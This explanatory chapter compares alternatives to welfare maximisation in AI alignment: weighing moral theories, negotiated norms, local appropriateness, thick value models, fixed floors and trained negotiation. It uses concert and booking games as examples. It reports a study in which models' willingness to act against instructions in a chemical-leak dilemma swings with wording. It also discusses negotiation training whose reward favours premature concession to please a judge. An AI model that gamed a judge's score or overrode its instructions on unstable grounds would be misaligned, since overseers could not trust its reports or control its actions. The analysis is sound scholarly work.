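A developer who is unsure which welfare function is right could keep several and weight each by her confidence in it. This idea comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which means being unsure what is right even when one knows the relevant facts. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in utilitarian welfare and 40 per cent confident in maximin. The sum and the average rank the concerts identically, but her choice between them changes the answer:

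| | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% sum, 40% minimum | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 60% average, 40% minimum | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Comparing moral theories raises the same problem as comparing Ruth's points with Karim's. Range normalisation has the same weakness here as it did with people, because an option that nobody wants can change which option wins. Stravinsky wins by 0.88 to 0.80 when the options include missing each other, but Bach wins by 0.6 to 0.4 when that option is removed.

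Voting avoids the need for a common scale or exchange rate between the theories. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. Suppose the sum has 40 per cent of the delegates, the minimum 35 and Nash welfare 25, and that Nash welfare is calculated from expected payoffs. The fair coin beats Bach by 60 to 40, because it ranks higher on both the minimum and Nash welfare. It also beats Stravinsky by 65 to 35, which makes it an attractive compromise.

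Simple voting also ignores how much is at stake. If 51 per cent of the delegates represent maximin, they can put all 1,000 people at 10.1, however strongly the utilitarian delegates object. Bargaining might prevent this, since the utilitarian delegates could offer to give way on many small issues in return for this large one. But a designer who wants to simulate that bargain has to specify how much each issue matters under each theory, which raises the scale problem again.

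The welfare-maximiser can add that weighing several functions produces another welfare function. For two people, the mixture of 60 per cent sum and 40 per cent minimum ranks outcomes exactly as inequality-averse welfare does with a penalty rate of 0.25, so the developer has chosen a penalty rate without knowing it. Replacing the sum with the average raises the rate to 0.4, which is above the threshold of one third at which the choice switches to Stravinsky.

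Disagreement between groups differs from one person's uncertainty. A committed utilitarian and a committed egalitarian may both be certain, so there is no shared level of confidence by which to weight their views. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it would be a vote, and would raise the usual questions about who gets to vote.

### Norms that the people affected could accept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should not maximise anyone's preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what matters but a poor target in themselves. They propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car would follow the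 rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming other people.

This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them. Its appeal is partly practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no company that could realistically build an AI system to serve all of humanity impartially has an incentive to do so. Norms, however, can work among self-interested parties, as long as each gains from general compliance. Learning a limited set of rules is also easier than inferring everyone's preferences and planning around them.

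The booking game suits this approach. Diners, restaurants and developers could agree that an assistant may hold only one table per meal. Each diner would get 3 instead of 2, and restaurants would lose less money on cancellations. They would not have to add up the gains, because everyone would be better off.

A negotiated standard can also protect people whose interests would be outweighed if everyone's preferences were added up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, so adding up their answers favours the model. Under a negotiated standard, the copyright holders might have a veto, on the grounds that mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously.

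In the concert game, the same approach has to choose between norms that favour different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two conceptions of a fair agreement. The thinner conception requires that everybody gains relative to a fair initial bargaining position and that the agreement satisfies some symmetry condition. This is close to Nash's approach to bargaining, and it also depends on the disagreement point. The thicker conception, which they favour, requires a standard that can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

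Reasonable rejection also seems to require comparing people. One simple way to apply it is to measure each person's complaint by how far they fall short of their best option, and minimise the largest complaint. Ruth's complaint is 2 at Stravinsky and Karim's is 1 at Bach. A coin with a two-thirds chance of Bach leaves each with an expected complaint of about 0.67. This differs from the fair coin that maximises Nash welfare, and the weighting changes if we rescale Karim's payoffs. Contractualists could measure complaints differently or assess them without numbers, but somebody still has to judge whose objection is stronger.

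Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several answers to the worry that people won't agree:

- AI systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, which would also save the cost of negotiating.
- Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can use its own, and the only loss is the gains from cooperation.
- Where a system does affect outsiders, people still have political means of agreeing on at least minimal safety standards.
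- Agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking all possible consequences.

The last answer seems right for many roles. For example, drivers with incompatible religions and politics all stop at red lights. The first answer is less secure, because a developer who uses hypothetical agreement needs a model of what people would have agreed to. If that model is the Nash solution, the assistant is still maximising a welfare function, namely Nash welfare. Actual agreement avoids this problem, but it reflects the participants' bargaining power.

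A welfare-maximiser could accept most of this and still use a welfare function to choose among norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge the results, and they concede that one might defend contractualist rules by their consequences. Welfare would then be the standard and norms the procedure. They prefer not to rely on this defence because people are unlikely ever to accept one scale for ranking consequences. Their strongest objections to maximisation concern a single system that plans for everybody, so those objections are weaker against someone who uses a welfare function to compare three proposed rules for booking assistants.

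### Local standards of appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, expect less agreement than the contractualists do. They reject the idea that society has a deep shared objective that people merely misunderstand. They argue that societies have ways of resolving conflicts, and so can work despite disagreements that no argument will remove. One of these ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate. It varies with the setting, is often arbitrary, changes over time, and gets much of its force from approval and disapproval, which they call sanctions.

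An AI system would then try to behave as its setting requires. For example, a comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service assistant may not. Leibo and colleagues think language models make this feasible because they have absorbed so much human behaviour. In an older thought experiment, a cleaning robot had to learn to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it seemed hard to write a reward that would teach this. A robot with a language model can be told to act like a human janitor.

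In the concert game, the assistants could follow a local custom, such as letting whoever suggested the outing choose the music. Leibo and colleagues give the example of friends who take turns paying for dinner. The assistants can follow such a custom without a payoff table, and an arbitrary custom gets both people to the same hall as well as any other. This is an advantage over welfare functions, which can disagree or produce ties.

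Customs help less when agents from different communities meet. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that learned opposite conventions for ambulances each behaved appropriately by the standards of its training, but together they blocked the road. Customs also help less with new technology, because no town has an old custom about software that reserves every restaurant table within minutes. Restaurants might develop one by refusing customers whose assistants do this, but the custom would then depend on who had the power to impose sanctions.

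Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can also stabilise bad behaviour. If an office's custom is that junior staff always take the worst shifts, an appropriate scheduling assistant will give them those shifts. A utilitarian or a supporter of maximin can at least state what is wrong with the custom. Leibo and colleagues could answer that customs change through criticism and collective action, and that a company which imposes its own welfare function may do more harm than the custom did. This is a good reason for caution about imposing welfare functions from outside, but it leaves open what the assistant should do while the office is still arguing.

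### Richer models of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead criticises welfare functions for discarding the reasons behind people's choices. Its example is someone who wants meaningful connection with other people. A social-media platform records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and it reaches the market as quarterly revenue. A system can raise all three numbers while the person scrolls alone, without the connection they wanted.

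Their remedy is "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing tastes and addictions, include shared norms, and record how one value supports another. They want institutions such as companies and regulators to use these models too, because an AI system that faithfully serves a badly directed institution still does harm. If a user asks for help with health, an assistant with a thick model might find out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

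Knowing why people have their preferences can sometimes make a bargaining problem easier. Suppose Karim dislikes the Bach concert only because it ends after his last train. An assistant that knew only his payoff of 1 would have no reason to look for a Bach matinee, but one that knew about the train would. The matinee might give payoffs of 4 and 2, which is at least as good for both people as either original concert. Every reasonable welfare function would then favour it, which would settle the dispute.

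If there is no matinee, however, knowing their reasons doesn't determine who gives way. In Baum's terms, a thick model improves measurement but doesn't settle aggregation. It also requires someone to decide what counts as a genuine value. Edelman and colleagues would include values that most people recognise as legitimate, which could disadvantage a minority with unusual ones. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, so there is little evidence about how often better descriptions of values would resolve real conflicts.

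### A fixed floor with variation above it

Approaches that start from what people want, agree on or consider appropriate inherit the faults in people's views. This is Kazeev and Phan's main objection in *Position* (2026). They note that caregivers inflict violent "discipline" on roughly 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide in a given month, and that in some countries most adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also object to contractualism because people who hold harmful values may endorse those values when they negotiate.

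One proposal sets a minimum standard that local preferences cannot override. Under it, an AI system should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must also be factually accurate, honest and lawful. It can't trade these constraints for better results. For example, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no useful action satisfies all the constraints, it can refuse.

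Kazeev and Phan allow wide variation above the floor. Systems should match their language, formality and date formats to the user, and adapt to legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or growth against conservation, where no external evidence makes one side plainly correct. The floor rules out treating bribery as an acceptable way to get a permit, even where bribery is common.

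Critics may say that such a floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that committing to it is a choice rooted in a tradition, but argue that its parts differ in structure from other values because we can check each one: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. They know of no comparable external check on views about gender roles.

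This distinction is useful, but it doesn't support everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They note that physical punishment at home remains lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would report evidence of harm, but accuracy alone doesn't require it to refuse help to a parent who has read the evidence. They say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, but those limits depend on a judgement about whose harm matters, which is the kind of judgement the floor was meant to avoid.

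The floor also does little to solve either of Ruth and Karim's problems. In the concert game, it usefully stops Ruth's assistant from falsely claiming that Stravinsky has sold out, but it doesn't settle which concert to choose, because both are honest and lawful choices. In the booking game, a competent assistant that puts its user first will book everywhere unless a law forbids it or a booking counts as a promise to turn up. Two assistants that meet every requirement can therefore still leave both diners with 2.

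Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose a minimum standard that makes almost no moral assumptions. An agent's decisions should stay the same when only the wording changes, shift in one direction as the stakes rise, and not be close to random. The agent should also avoid any option that every stakeholder ranks below another permitted one. Only this last condition is a moral commitment, and it requires no comparison between people.

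One study tested nine leading models in three scripted dilemmas. In one, an agent detects a growing chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of severity, and the models faced each combination 100 times. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. At the same level of severity, changing only the wording changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. Each test involved one artificial decision, so the size of the effect may differ in real use. But a model this sensitive to wording couldn't reliably follow a negotiated norm or maximise a welfare function.

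### Experiments in reaching agreement

Several of these alternatives depend on people or their agents reaching agreements, and researchers have begun to build systems that help. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described a language model that drafts a statement from the opinions of a discussion group, collects the members' criticisms and revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. Members decided what to endorse, but they saw only drafts that the system had selected by predicting how each member would rank them and combining the predictions with a voting rule.

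More recent work trains the models themselves to negotiate. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model opposing outlooks, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had them discuss invented dilemmas. It used 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of outlooks. The copies talked for up to seven rounds, stopping once another language model judged that they had agreed on a concrete plan. A judge then scored the plan from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree scored zero. Training made the learning copy more likely to give the kinds of replies it had given in higher-scoring conversations.

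During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A different language model then compared answers for how well they resolved conflicts. In its consistent judgements, it rated the trained model's answers above the original model's 63.0 per cent of the time when answers were generated with some randomness, and 57.1 per cent of the time without randomness. The second figure varied widely between runs.

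Results from a third model give some support to doubts about direct maximisation. Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained that model to score well on Collective Agency without any negotiation. It beat the original model on Collective Agency but won only 41.8 per cent of comparisons on resolving conflicts, often because its proposals were admirable but impractical. Training can therefore raise a model's collective score without making it good at settling disputes. The researchers did not test which part of the new training accounted for the difference, so the dilemmas may have helped as much as the negotiation.

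The results provide much less evidence about whether the agreements were good for both sides. No humans judged them, and the researchers didn't measure how far each plan satisfied the two outlooks. They acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise. The reward encourages this, since agreeing to a plan that scores 1 is better than holding out and scoring nothing. A copy that gave in to every demand could score well as long as the judge liked the plan. An assistant that learned to do this would represent Karim poorly, especially if Ruth's had learned to concede little.

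In one printed example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy of the model has to protect confidentiality and the other has to seek justice. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and claims that this ensures the prisoner's exoneration. But the dilemma is hard because the client might refuse, and the copies reached agreement by assuming that they could satisfy both values.

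### Who takes part, who loses, and what happens without agreement

Welfare-maximisers can reply to every alternative that somebody still has to decide who takes part, what happens if agreement fails and who bears the losses. They can add that a welfare function at least makes the last two decisions explicit. The table applies this reply to each approach.

| Approach | What happens when people still disagree | Whether a welfare function comes back |
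|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A default applies, such as keeping the current arrangement | No, unless someone narrows the class to get an answer |
| Weighing several functions | The weights decide | Yes, the mixture is one |
| Voting among functions | The majority decides | Not in a simple vote, but the functions cast the votes |
| Actual agreement on norms | Each party uses its own system, or politics decides | No |
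| Hypothetical agreement on norms | The developer's model of the bargain decides | Usually, inside the model |
| Local appropriateness | Custom and sanctions decide | No |
| Thick models of value | The approach needs a further rule | Often, to settle what remains |
| Fixed floor | The system refuses, or treats the choice as a legitimate trade-off | Not for the floor, possibly above it |
| Training to negotiate | The reward penalises disagreement | A single collective score comes back, though not a sum of individual welfare |

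The reply is right that these approaches need further rules, but those rules don't have to include a welfare function. Ruth and Karim could take turns choosing the concert, and they might both accept this as fair without giving anybody's enjoyment a number. Majority votes, queues and coin tosses also decide who loses out without scoring outcomes. A welfare-maximiser can object that we need some standard to tell good procedures from bad ones. But people who dispute that standard will need a procedure for choosing a welfare function, so welfare maximisation needs a further rule too.

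The approaches that avoid a welfare function have different drawbacks. Dominance and floors leave hard choices unresolved, and whoever benefits from the default has a reason to keep them that way. If Ruth and Karim already go to Bach concerts every week, dominance gives Ruth's assistant no reason to change the arrangement. Actual agreements and customs settle such choices, but can favour the stronger party. For example, a tenant who needs a flat by Friday may sincerely agree to a bad lease.

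Like welfare maximisation, all the alternatives require a decision about who is included. Dominance compares the welfare of people on a list, so someone must decide who is on it. Contractualists want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate, which leaves open who is relevant. Customs belong to a community with members and outsiders, and someone has to set a fixed floor. If two sellers' pricing agents agreed on a norm against undercutting each other, its terms would not show what their customers had lost.
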